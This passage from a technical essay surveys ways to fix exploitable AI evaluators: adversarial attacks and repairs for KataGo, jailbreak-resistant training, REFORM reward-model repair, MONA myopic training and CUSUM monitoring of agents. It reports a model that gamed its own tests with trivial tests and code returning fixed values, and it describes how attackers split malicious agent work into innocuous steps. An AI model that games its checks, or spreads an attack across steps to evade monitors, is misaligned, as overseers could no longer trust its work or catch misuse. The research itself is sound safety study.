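Go should be one of the easier domains in which to repair an evaluator. KataGo already plays far better than people, its opponents can only make legal moves, and the defense against the ring attack is simple enough to explain to a novice. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described a hopeful case, in which KataGo has one or two bugs that further training could remove, and a worrying case, in which someone can always train a new adversary with a new exploit, however many problems the developers fix.

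Wu, KataGo's developer, made the first repair. Since December 2022, some of KataGo's self-play games have started from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. Their share grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring.

The original adversary stopped winning only after several hundred million training steps. Researchers then trained it further against the repaired versions, and by May 2023 it was winning 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The December 2023 version of KataGo had trained on ring positions for more than three times as long but still lost most of its games to a newly tuned attack. Wu added positions from that attack in February 2024. The attack won only 3% of games against the May 2024 version, but another round of tuning produced an adversary that built a larger, oblong ring and won 75%.

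Tseng and colleagues report that further training brought the adversary's win rate against the repaired system from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. They give no visit count for that figure, although their detailed results depend heavily on the amount of search. Training the adversary with the larger ring, including the earlier adversaries it was developed from, took 9% as much compute as training the KataGo it beat. The final stage took 293 GPU-days (days of work on one V100 graphics card), less than 1% of KataGo's total.

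The December 2023 version also had a weakness that involved no ring. An adversary got KataGo to give away two stones as if it could then take one back. The rules forbade the recapture because it would have repeated an earlier board position, and a dead group belonging to the adversary came back to life. This "gift attack" used 6% of KataGo's compute and won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, where KataGo's play is already superhuman. After Wu added positions from the attack to the training data, it won none of 200 games. In both cases, training on a known attack nearly eliminated it but gave much less protection against the next one.

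### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If one repair protects mainly against one attack, an obvious next step is to keep repairing until no new attack works. The team started from the June 2022 version of KataGo, which had no ring training. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until its results against the latest adversary levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself.

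With 256 visits, the defender soon won more than 95% of games against each new adversary, and it kept beating the older ones. The nine defence stages took 282 GPU-days in total, while the attack stages took 5,114, about 18 times as much. This is good evidence for one part of the repair view, that removing a known attack takes much less compute than finding it.

Even so, the ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits. It had used 26% as much compute as the defender, whose total includes the compute for the adversaries it trained against. The ninth adversary had also followed the defender through every round, an advantage that a real attacker would not have. So the team trained another adversary from an early version of the original that had not yet discovered rings. The new adversary also discovered rings and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using 5% of the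 defender's compute.

The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring held together partly by "bamboo joints", two pairs of stones with a gap between them. These joints are normally strong, because if the opponent plays in the gap, the defender can still connect through the remaining space. The adversary then threatened to split one of the joints. KataGo connected it, as players usually should, and the adversary captured the whole ring on the next move.

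The experiment only partly tested what repetition could achieve. Several adversaries in the later rounds had learned to win only when KataGo searched very little, so the defender was training against weak attacks, and the team ran out of compute after round nine. The repairs also left the final defender weaker than the original KataGo, which won 66% of their games at 4,096 visits each.

### A different network

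Wu's double-counting hypothesis attributes the fault to convolutional networks, which suggested changing the network's design to repair it. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer entirely on its own games. It reached the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professional players.

The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The further training took 409 GPU-days, and the adversary's total training came to more than four times the transformer's. Because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, the compute shares are not comparable with the others here. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the cause of the error, but not about how much compute an attack needs. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and grew as the program became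 stronger, as it also did in a convolutional network trained for comparison.

A mixture of the two designs did better in a later test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two ten-block networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other used transformer blocks for three of the ten. Each network then played the original ring adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's repairs had also looked good against the original adversary.

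KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a Go analysis service, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but it does not report any tests against ring attacks. An undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, still lists circular groups as a weakness of Go programs.

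### More search at play time

Another repair is more search, which leaves the network's errors in place but can let the program find them by looking ahead. In a ring position constructed on a small 11-by-11 board, black was winning. The transformer program put white's chance of winning at 80% with 512 visits and 6.5% with 2,048.

In full games, the benefit depended on the attack. The table shows each adversary's win rate at two levels of search. Compute shares are the team's own estimates, given as percentages of the compute used to train the defending program. The team put the original attack at 10%, below Wang and colleagues' 14%, because it estimated that KataGo's training had used more compute.

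| Defender | Adversary | Compute share | Wins with less search | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no repair | original ring | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | newly tuned ring | 13% | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | ninth-round adversary | 26% | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
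| After nine rounds | new, with bamboo joints | 5% | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | new, passes for its first few moves | 9% | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

More search nearly eliminates two of these attacks. The gift attack also nearly disappeared, declining sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, attributed the difference between gift and ring attacks to how far ahead KataGo must search. In the gift attack, KataGo's mistake comes a small, fixed number of moves before the damage, so a slightly deeper search finds it. In a ring attack, the deciding move can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so an attacker can counter deeper search by setting the trap further ahead, as the original adversary did. Search is therefore a weaker remedy for gradual steering than for errors whose consequences appear quickly.

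The program needed more extra search against the strongest adversaries than it needs to beat a copy of itself whose search is fixed. Extra search therefore helped, but less than it does in ordinary play.

### Why each repair protected so little else

Tseng and colleagues blame poor generalisation and too little variety in training. Nearly all the reliable attacks were versions of one trick. They varied in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, but a person can beat all of them by capturing the inner group first. KataGo seems to have learned to counter each version separately. Self-play may make this worse, because an opponent with the same blind spot rarely punishes a mistaken rule about which groups are safe.

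Different repairs also left some of the same errors. The ninth-round adversary had never trained against the December 2023 version of KataGo, yet won 36% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

Supporters of repair can point out that the attacks became weaker. The unrepaired KataGo lost 82% of its games even with a million visits, while no adversary won more than 56% against a repaired version of KataGo at 65,536 visits. Imitating the attacks by hand also became harder in one case. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the December 2023 attack at 512 visits, and he succeeded by making the final threat with a move that also had another natural purpose. But he beat the same version with the larger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. All the repaired versions still failed the team's most practical standard, which is that a program should not lose games that an ordinary player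 could have saved by taking over at the right moment.

Finding attacks took far more resources than defending against them, so a faster way of generating varied attacks would allow many more rounds of training. The team also suggests training against a population of different strategies, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

The last suggestion bears on a general objection to repair, that the attacker can adapt after each fix. *AutoDojo* (2026) makes this objection about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. The benchmark keeps rewording these instructions until they get past the defence in place. *AutoDojo* describes retraining a detector on the reworded text as worthwhile, but the benchmark can then be run again against the retrained detector. The most robust defences in its tests restricted where the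 agent could get the inputs for its tools, and did not try to recognise malicious text.

An overseer is in a better position than a published Go program because its developers can correct it while the policy is still in training. They can then make the last change, provided that someone notices the error before the policy has learned to depend on it. They lose this advantage if the policy can also mislead the people who supply the corrections.

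### Repairing language models and reward models

Alternating attack and defence has worked well on a chat model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking language model and a defending one together, then ran several established attacks afresh against the result. PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to keep rewriting a harmful request until the target complies, became less successful. PAIR's success rate fell from 45% to 7%, and TAP's from 49% to 10%. The success rate of GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, fell from 62% to 25%. These attacks adapt to the defended model, so the results are stronger evidence than a test on a fixed list of prompts. The test was still milder than the one KataGo faced, because nobody trained a new attacker against the finished defender for hundreds of GPU-days. The attacks also look for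 one effective prompt and don't build up to a harmful answer over a conversation.

*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that finds a reward model's errors and retrains the model on them. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The paper defines an error as a good answer that scores below the bad one in its pair, or a bad answer that scores above the good one.

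The difficulty is to find such answers without asking a person to judge each one. To produce bad answers with high scores, Pathmanathan and Huang start with a language model $\pi^-$ trained on the preferences in reverse, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each step it proposes its $k$ most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the method picks

$$\arg\max_{v} \; \big[\, r(x, y_{<i}, v) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\big]$$

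Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far, $v$ is a candidate token and $r$ is the reward model's score. The second term, with weight $\alpha$, keeps the text fluent. The model that writes the answer should make it bad, and the method's choice of tokens should give it a high score. A reversed version of the procedure starts from a well-behaved model and looks for good answers with low scores.

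They applied this to the 5% of training pairs they expected to influence the reward model most and kept the variants that the reward model misjudged. They then trained a new reward model on the original data plus the corrected pairs. The tests used a 7-billion-parameter model and two public datasets about helpful and harmless answers. The new reward model handled padding, repetition, capital letters and misspelled harmful words better, without losing accuracy on ordinary answers. Chat models trained with it did as well as those trained with the original on measures such as readability, usefulness and variety.

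REFORM beat simpler ways of finding errors mostly on good answers that scored too low. Random changes and prompts based on known weaknesses also found bad answers that scored too high. Training rewards a policy for bad answers that score too high, so REFORM's advantage is smallest where the pressure on an overseer is greatest. The robustness tests also used changes chosen in advance and did not measure whether a policy trained against the repaired reward model found new errors in it.

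Pathmanathan and Huang tested the repaired model only on single answers to single prompts, not against a policy that acts over many steps in an environment. Extending the method to longer tasks would require a substitute for the reversed model, which is useful only if we know in advance that an answer is bad. In the camera example from the first section, each push of a box looks the same in the good run and the bad one, so a search for misjudged runs would need an independent way to tell that the second box should not have gone into the hole.

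## The case for removing the reward for steering

Repairing an evaluator requires finding its mistakes. Another approach leaves them in place and changes what training rewards. Steering depends on early steps that achieve nothing by themselves, such as pushing a box in front of a camera. Training teaches such a step only if the step receives some of the reward from the later misjudgement. If it never does, the policy has no incentive to set up a misjudgement, even one that nobody could have detected. This works only against steering by the policy being trained, not by an opponent or a user.

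### Learners that change their own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents an early version of the idea. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. The paper's example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks, which can raise its score either by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

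An incentive for a behaviour is "present" if the behaviour would raise the learner's score, and "hidden" if the learner acts as though the incentive didn't exist. Driving users away raises the score only later, so the incentive to do so should stay hidden from a myopic learner, which learns only from the immediate result of each action.

To test this, they used a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. The reward depends on the agent's current choice and its previous one:

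| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −1/2, so a far-sighted agent should cooperate. The agent in this test is supposed to be myopic, so cooperation counts as failure, because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its own future situation. In a second test, the learner has to guess two random numbers, and a deliberately bad guess for one makes the other easier to predict next time.

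Plain myopic learners almost always passed. The next experiments added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often failed both tests, although each learner was still myopic and the scoring had not changed. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to have higher rewards when selection took place, so the method kept them.

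One algorithm, Q-learning, failed without any such selection. It estimates the value of each action from experience, and in three of five runs it cooperated about 80–90% of the time, even though it gave future rewards no weight. Its estimate for each action came largely from periods when it was repeating that action. This pulled the estimate for cooperating towards 0 and the one for defecting towards −1/2, so defecting no longer looked clearly better.

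Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy: repeatedly moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This brought failures close to the normal level in both tests, but it didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had shifted users' interests faster and further than ordinary training.

These environments are tiny and were built to contain the incentive. They do show that setting the discount factor to zero is not enough to make a learner myopic, since any later stage that selects on long-run results can bring the incentive back. By the same logic, developers who train a model myopically but then choose among versions by their scores over whole tasks would reintroduce some of it. A similar loop exists in chatbots. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats the user and the model as one system in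 which the model's answers influence the prompts it receives next.

### How MONA works

A purely myopic agent is of little use when rewards come late. In the box world from the first section, five of the six moves in an honest run earn no reward. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", therefore adds an overseer's judgement of where each step is likely to lead.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest total of present and future rewards:

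$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E} \sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j) \Big)$$

The sum is what makes steering pay, because it credits an early action with everything that follows, including rewards that an evaluator gives by mistake. Myopic optimisation removes the sum, which is the same as setting $\gamma$ to 0:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \; r(s_i, a)$$

MONA then splits the reward into the immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval term $r^A$:

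$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \big)$$

The approval term is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. It can come from a person, a reward model or a long research project, but it must not depend on what happens after the action. The agent can still learn long plans if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance.

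Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what each kind of agent gains by influencing. They draw the training set-up as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a "control incentive" on a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action through that variable to something the agent is trying to maximise. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later state to every later reward:

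$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

Here $s_i$ is the state that action $a_i$ produces. The ordinary agent therefore has a control incentive on all states $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and all rewards $r_i, \dots, r_T$. Under MONA, the agent chooses $a_i$ to maximise only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, so it has a control incentive on these two and on $s_i$, but on no later state or reward.

The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from how the diagram is drawn. The theorem does not remove the agent's incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad action look promising to the person rating it.

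### Writing one's own tests

In the main experiment with a language model, Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve programming problems. First it wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output. Then it wrote a program and received a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. A second copy of the model rated the tests for correctness but wasn't told to check whether they covered the problem well. This setup imitates a situation where developers can't fully check a system's work and rely on the system for part of the evaluation.

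The model was already good at such problems, so the team told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, ten times each. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward the program earned later.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it settled on programs that always returned one fixed value. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. For the sorting problem, the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Its programs did better on the good tests, although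 they earned a lower measured reward.

Two details of the scoring strengthened the incentive to cheat. The reward for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the reward for the program, and each character of the program carried a penalty of 0.002. Returning the list unsorted made the program eight characters shorter, which reduced the penalty by 0.016.

It is less obvious why the MONA agent wrote good tests. A trivial test can be correct, so a rater that scores only correctness should give it full marks. Filan (2025) raised this point with co-author David Lindner in the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Lindner replied that the model doesn't tend to write trivial tests at first and that MONA gives it no incentive to start. He thought the main reason, though, was that the rater probably gave higher scores to more thorough tests without being told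 to. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

The experiment shows that removing credit from later steps can prevent the cheating, but not that this would be enough with an overseer who is indifferent between good and bad preparation. Lindner thinks such indifference is unlikely in practice, because preparing a trick usually looks odd for the task and even a confused overseer would rate it a little lower. That seems plausible for repeated tests, but less certain for a system that is good at making odd steps look sensible.

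In a separate experiment on loan decisions, ordinary training similarly taught the model to use information it was supposed to ignore, while MONA did not. The team also expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude in an auction game, but it never did so reliably, so the game couldn't test whether MONA would prevent collusion.

### The two boxes, one move at a time

The effect of MONA can be calculated in the box world, which the team calls Camera Dropbox. In the layout from the first section, an honest run had a return of 0.94 and the camera-blocking run had a return of 1.88, so ordinary training teaches the agent to block the camera.

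MONA simulated an overseer by working out a policy that does the task as intended and using that policy's value in each state as the approval. If the policy needs $k$ more moves to finish, the approval is $1 - 0.01k$.

The first two moves of the camera-blocking run push box B down to the bottom row, and they turn out to be harmless. From there, the agent can walk round to B's right side in two moves and push B into the hole in two more. Nothing then stands between B and the camera, so the camera sees it go in and the episode ends with the honest score of 0.94. The two plans separate at the third move:

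| Third move | Immediate reward | Approval | MONA's score | Return from here if the plan continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step right, to get behind box B | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 |
| Push box A left, towards the second score | −0.01 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 2 − 0.10 = 1.90 |

The second option scores 0.94 higher under ordinary training, while the first scores 0.02 higher under MONA. The simulated overseer rates the push lower because the agent would need two extra moves to get back to the job, so the overseer doesn't need to know about the trick.

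MONA removes the incentive to set up the trick but still rewards the agent for finishing it. If the agent is already one push away from scoring with a second box, that push earns an immediate reward of 1, so by the same arithmetic a MONA agent makes it.

The margin of 0.02 is also why the quality of approval matters. The team added random noise to the approval values to simulate a worse overseer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the wrong move in the table scores higher about 44% of the time. At 0.9, one of the levels they tested, the choice is nearly random.

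### Looking further ahead

A developer can make up for poor-quality approval by letting the agent learn from real rewards a few moves ahead. With an optimisation horizon of $M$ moves, the agent maximises the rewards from the next $M$ moves plus the overseer's approval of the state it then reaches. MONA uses $M = 1$, and ordinary training uses an $M$ that covers the whole episode.

Farquhar and colleagues tried horizons from 1 move up to the full 50. With perfect approval, the agent with a horizon of 1 did not learn to block the camera, and cheating became more common as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, agents with short horizons often failed at the task altogether. Even then, agents with a middle range of horizons did well without cheating.

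With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to get a box into the hole, but it cheated less than with very noisy approval. In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it cheated. But a developer who doesn't know what the tricks are can't calculate this limit and would have to guess cautiously.

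An agent can also fall into a trick that is longer than its horizon. In the layout above, an agent that looks ten moves ahead may make the first two moves of the twelve-move trick because they also begin an honest run. The second box is then exactly ten moves away, and the agent can see the larger reward. The paper describes this possibility in general terms and gives it as a reason why the team could not prove that a short horizon rules out long tricks. The team considers such an accidental discovery much less dangerous than a deliberate search, which is reasonable but rests on judgement.

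The team also trained neural networks on the box world, starting some of them from a policy that always cheated. MONA trained the cheating away in about as many steps as it needed to teach the task from scratch. This is evidence that MONA changes what the agent gains from cheating and doesn't merely keep it from discovering the trick.

### Approval that depends on results

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, a myopic agent will learn that best policy. They offer this as evidence that MONA need not sacrifice performance. But in the box world, the best policy according to the camera's reward is to block the camera. With approval based on that policy, the push shown in the table would score −0.01 + 1.91 = 1.90, and an agent that looks one move ahead would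 choose to push.

The team showed a version of this problem in the loan task. They let a frozen model finish the task and used the result as approval, instead of asking a rater whether a first step looked good. Although the agent was still learning from one step at a time, the cheating came back because the agent had learned to influence what the frozen model did next.

The MONA paper recommends keeping approval as independent of outcomes as possible. In the safest form, the overseer judges whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. The paper expects a looser form to be the right choice in many cases, with the overseer predicting how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. Handing the prediction to someone better informed can be risky. For example, traders in a prediction market might foresee that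 a trick will earn a high reward and bid accordingly, without mentioning that it is a trick. If the overseer plays out the agent's plan and rewards the result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

*RLHS* (2025) argues for nearly the opposite approach, which is to show evaluators simulated outcomes before they give feedback. It attributes much of the misalignment of chatbots to feedback that people give before they know how the advice turned out. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, training on feedback given after seeing simulated outcomes produced more useful advice than standard training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high.

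The two proposals address different failures. Simulated outcomes help with the single-step problem of answers that merely sound good, but they also reward an early step for its effect on a later judgement, which MONA is designed to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues would keep approval based on foresight and deal with flattering answers by other means, such as giving raters better tools. The evidence in *RLHS* seems more relevant to chatbots whose answers users act on straight away. The case for MONA is stronger when a system takes many actions and can alter how people will judge it later.

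Filan put a further objection to Lindner, crediting it to the researcher Richard Ngo. Even when nobody looks at outcomes, a person who judges an action has to imagine where it leads, and can be wrong about that too. In Ngo's example, an AI is writing a book, and a reader approves the first paragraph because they imagine a book that will sell well and don't realise that it will be propaganda. Myopic training would then reward the first step of a long and harmful plan.

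The theorem doesn't exclude this, since the agent still has an incentive to influence approval. But under MONA the agent has to win approval with a single action, and earlier training gave it no reason to make the situation confusing first. Lindner points out that in a long episode under ordinary training, the agent can move step by step into situations that people no longer understand, where they are likely to trust the numerical reward more than their own judgement.

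### What MONA leaves unsolved

A policy trained with MONA can still cheat within one step. In the programming task, agents sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. MONA isn't designed to prevent this, so the team relied on the penalty for long programs. They argue that such tricks are easier to find than multi-step ones because one step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead an overseer. This holds only if people can evaluate each step accurately, so they recommend keeping steps small enough for that.

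Single-step cheating can be a large share of the problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained chat models first on single replies and then on whole conversations. In both cases, the reward model's scores kept rising after the quality of the conversations had begun to fall. The policies also used some of the same tricks in both cases, such as asking several questions at once, so a shorter horizon would not have removed those tricks. The paper also notes that models trained on one reply at a time learn to do well on the next turn in ways that make the conversation as a whole worse.

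Cheating can also change from one kind to the other during training. Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model take over the second step of the loan task and compared its reward with that of the agent trained in the ordinary way. Early on, the frozen model did almost as well, so the cheating worked without coordination between the two steps. Later, the agent did much better with its own second step than with the frozen model's. They concluded that a single-step trick had developed into one that needed both steps.

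That measure is not conclusive by itself, because the MONA agent showed a similar gap just from learning to make better decisions. But it suggests that early cheating may be a poor guide to whether to use MONA, because a trick that starts out simple may become more complex if training continues to reward it.

MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The loss is greater when more of an agent's advantage comes from plans that only make sense afterwards. AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move in 2016 that experts first took for a mistake, would have been hard to learn with MONA. A MONA agent can still do more than imitate. If the approval reflects the values of an expert policy, the agent will do at least as well as that expert by the environment's own reward, because it can choose the best available action at each step.

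Finally, removing the incentive for a behaviour does not guarantee that an agent will avoid it. The agent may have acquired long-term aims elsewhere in its training and pursue them without any reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes how an agent that cares only about its own episode can still act for the benefit of others because it is unsure which episode it is in. In one example, an agent can give up 1 point to give 10 points to the agent in the previous episode. This becomes attractive if it expects the next agent to reason the same way. In the Q-learning failure that Krueger and colleagues found, the agent likewise benefits from a link between its own choice and similar choices at other times.

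For these reasons, and because MONA would probably reduce performance, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to improve monitoring first and correct bad behaviour when they found it. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable and no monitor could be trusted to catch them all. They compare using a weak monitor's alarms as a training signal in such cases to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic. It can make matters worse, because ordinary reinforcement learning may teach the agent to avoid the alarm and keep the behaviour.

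### Follow-up work

Later tests of MONA have been small. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) repackaged the MONA team's code and read the results of the neural-network experiment from the team's released data. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% of runs cheating and 7.7% doing the task as intended. With MONA, 0% cheated and 99.9% did the task as intended. These figures confirm the original finding, but they don't come from a new run of the experiment.

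Heath's own experiments replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to an honest run and to a cheating run, and the difference between their estimates served as approval. In the best trial, no run cheated, but only 11.9% did the task. Training also lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so this result is almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

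The design has a more basic weakness as a test of MONA. Its cheating classifier needs examples that somebody has identified as cheating, but MONA's main attraction is that nobody has to recognise the cheating. A more informative experiment would train an overseer only on judgements of what looks useful, then train an agent against it for as long as the original experiment did.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), which shares a co-author with the MONA paper, presents a method that, unlike MONA, relies on recognising tricks. It improves a language model by rewriting the model's instructions, without changing its weights. When the reward has a loophole, the improved instructions tend to describe in plain language how to exploit it. A person can then delete that part and keep the legitimate improvements. Because the optimiser uses the full reward,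 it could keep good strategies that MONA would lose, provided that the person reading the instructions can tell which ones are good.

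## The case for monitoring the whole sequence of steps

A developer can't use training incentives to change how an opponent or a user behaves, but can still monitor what they do. Supporters of sequential monitoring argue that steps that look harmless individually can together be strong evidence of wrongdoing, so a monitor should keep a record of earlier steps and combine the evidence from all of them.

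*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI office assistant to find a strategy document, then look up a contact, and then email the document to that contact. All three are routine office tasks, but here the document is confidential and the contact works for a possible competitor. A monitor that still has both facts when the third request arrives has good reason to block it.

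In 2025 attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets around the world, dividing the work into small tasks that looked like routine security checks. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic identified the misuse only afterwards, by combining evidence from separate sessions. A monitor has to combine such evidence while there is still time to intervene, so its speed matters as well as its accuracy.

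### Adding up weak evidence

In the office example, two facts are enough to decide whether to raise an alarm. Often, though, each step is only slightly more suspicious than normal, and the question is how many such steps justify an alarm. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1950s as sequential change detection, which is used for tasks such as quality control in factories.

The monitor gives each step a score $X_t$. Scores vary around an average that is higher during steering. A good monitor has few false alarms and a short detection delay. Let $F$ be the average number of steps between false alarms when nothing is wrong, so the false-alarm rate is $1/F$. The detection delay is the number of steps between the start of steering and the alarm. Making a monitor more sensitive shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, so a fair comparison of two monitors holds $F$ fixed.

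A per-step monitor looks only at the current score. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total instead. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954:

$$G_t = \max\left(0,\; G_{t-1} + \log\frac{p_1(X_t)}{p_0(X_t)}\right), \qquad G_0 = 0$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of scores in normal operation and $p_1$ is their distribution during steering. The logarithm is positive when a score is more likely during steering than in normal operation, and negative when it is less likely. The alarm goes off when $G_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

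The total can never fall below zero. Otherwise, an attacker could behave normally for a thousand steps, pushing the total far down, and then steer for a long time before it rose back to zero.

Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and steering raises the mean by $m$. The logarithm then simplifies to $m(X_t - m/2)$. The monitor subtracts a baseline of $m/2$, halfway between the two means, and multiplies the result by $m$. With $m = 0.5$, the scores 0.9, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.1 take the total to 0.325, 0.1, 0.325 and 0.75. About one normal score in seven exceeds 1.1, so none of these scores is unusual, but the total is already rising.

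### How soon an alarm can come

During steering, each score raises the total by an average of

$$D = \mathbb{E}_1\left[\log\frac{p_1(X)}{p_0(X)}\right]$$

This is the information gained per step, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the bell curves above, it equals $m^2/2$. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, the best achievable delay is about

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln F}{D}$$

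Lorden's result concerns the worst case over every possible starting time for the change and every possible run of scores before it, as the review *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains. Lorden also showed that CUSUM reaches this limit as $F$ grows, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay for a given $F$.

From any given starting point, the probability that normal scores raise the evidence to a height $h$ is at most $e^{-h}$. An alarm height of $\ln F$ therefore keeps false alarms at least $F$ steps apart on average. During steering, the evidence climbs by about $D$ per step, so it reaches the alarm height in about $\ln F / D$ steps. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the same false-alarm guarantee to decide when a language model has settled on an answer and can stop reasoning.

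With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, $\ln F$ is 9.21 and the delay is about $18.4/m^2$, or roughly 74 steps at $m = 0.5$ and 1,840 at $m = 0.1$. If each step also moves the environment a distance $m$ towards the error region, the faster attacker moves it 37 units before the alarm and the slower one moves it 184, five times as far.

These figures exaggerate the slower attacker's advantage. The formula holds in the limit of very rare false alarms, and one per 10,000 steps is not rare enough when the shifts are small. A total that moves in tiny increments takes longer to reach a given height by chance, so the monitor can use a lower alarm height. At $m = 0.1$, an alarm height of 9.21 would produce a false alarm only about once every two million steps.

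More accurate formulas exist for both quantities:

$$F \approx \frac{e^h - h - 1}{D}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{h - 1 + e^{-h}}{D}$$

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) prove in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that such expressions, which earlier work treated as approximations, become exact when the shift shrinks as false alarms become rarer. With $F = 10{,}000$, the expressions give delays of about 49 steps at $m = 0.5$ and 605 at $m = 0.1$. During those delays, the attackers move about 25 and 61 units respectively, so the slower one gets about two and a half times as far.

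The table compares a per-step monitor with two CUSUM monitors, one designed for each shift. All three have one false alarm per 10,000 steps, and the entries are approximate delays in steps.

| Shift during steering | Per-step monitor | CUSUM designed for 0.5 | CUSUM designed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,550 | 49 | 87 |
| 0.1 | 6,760 | 1,490 | 605 |

The reason to add up evidence is that the first column of delays differs from the other two. The difference is large only for weak signals. A single blatant step that shifts the score by 5 would set off the per-step monitor nine times in ten.

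In the game described earlier, the adversary took more than a hundred moves to surround KataGo's ring, so a delay of 49 steps would also have been short enough to save it. But KataGo had no score that rose during those moves.

### What the formula assumes

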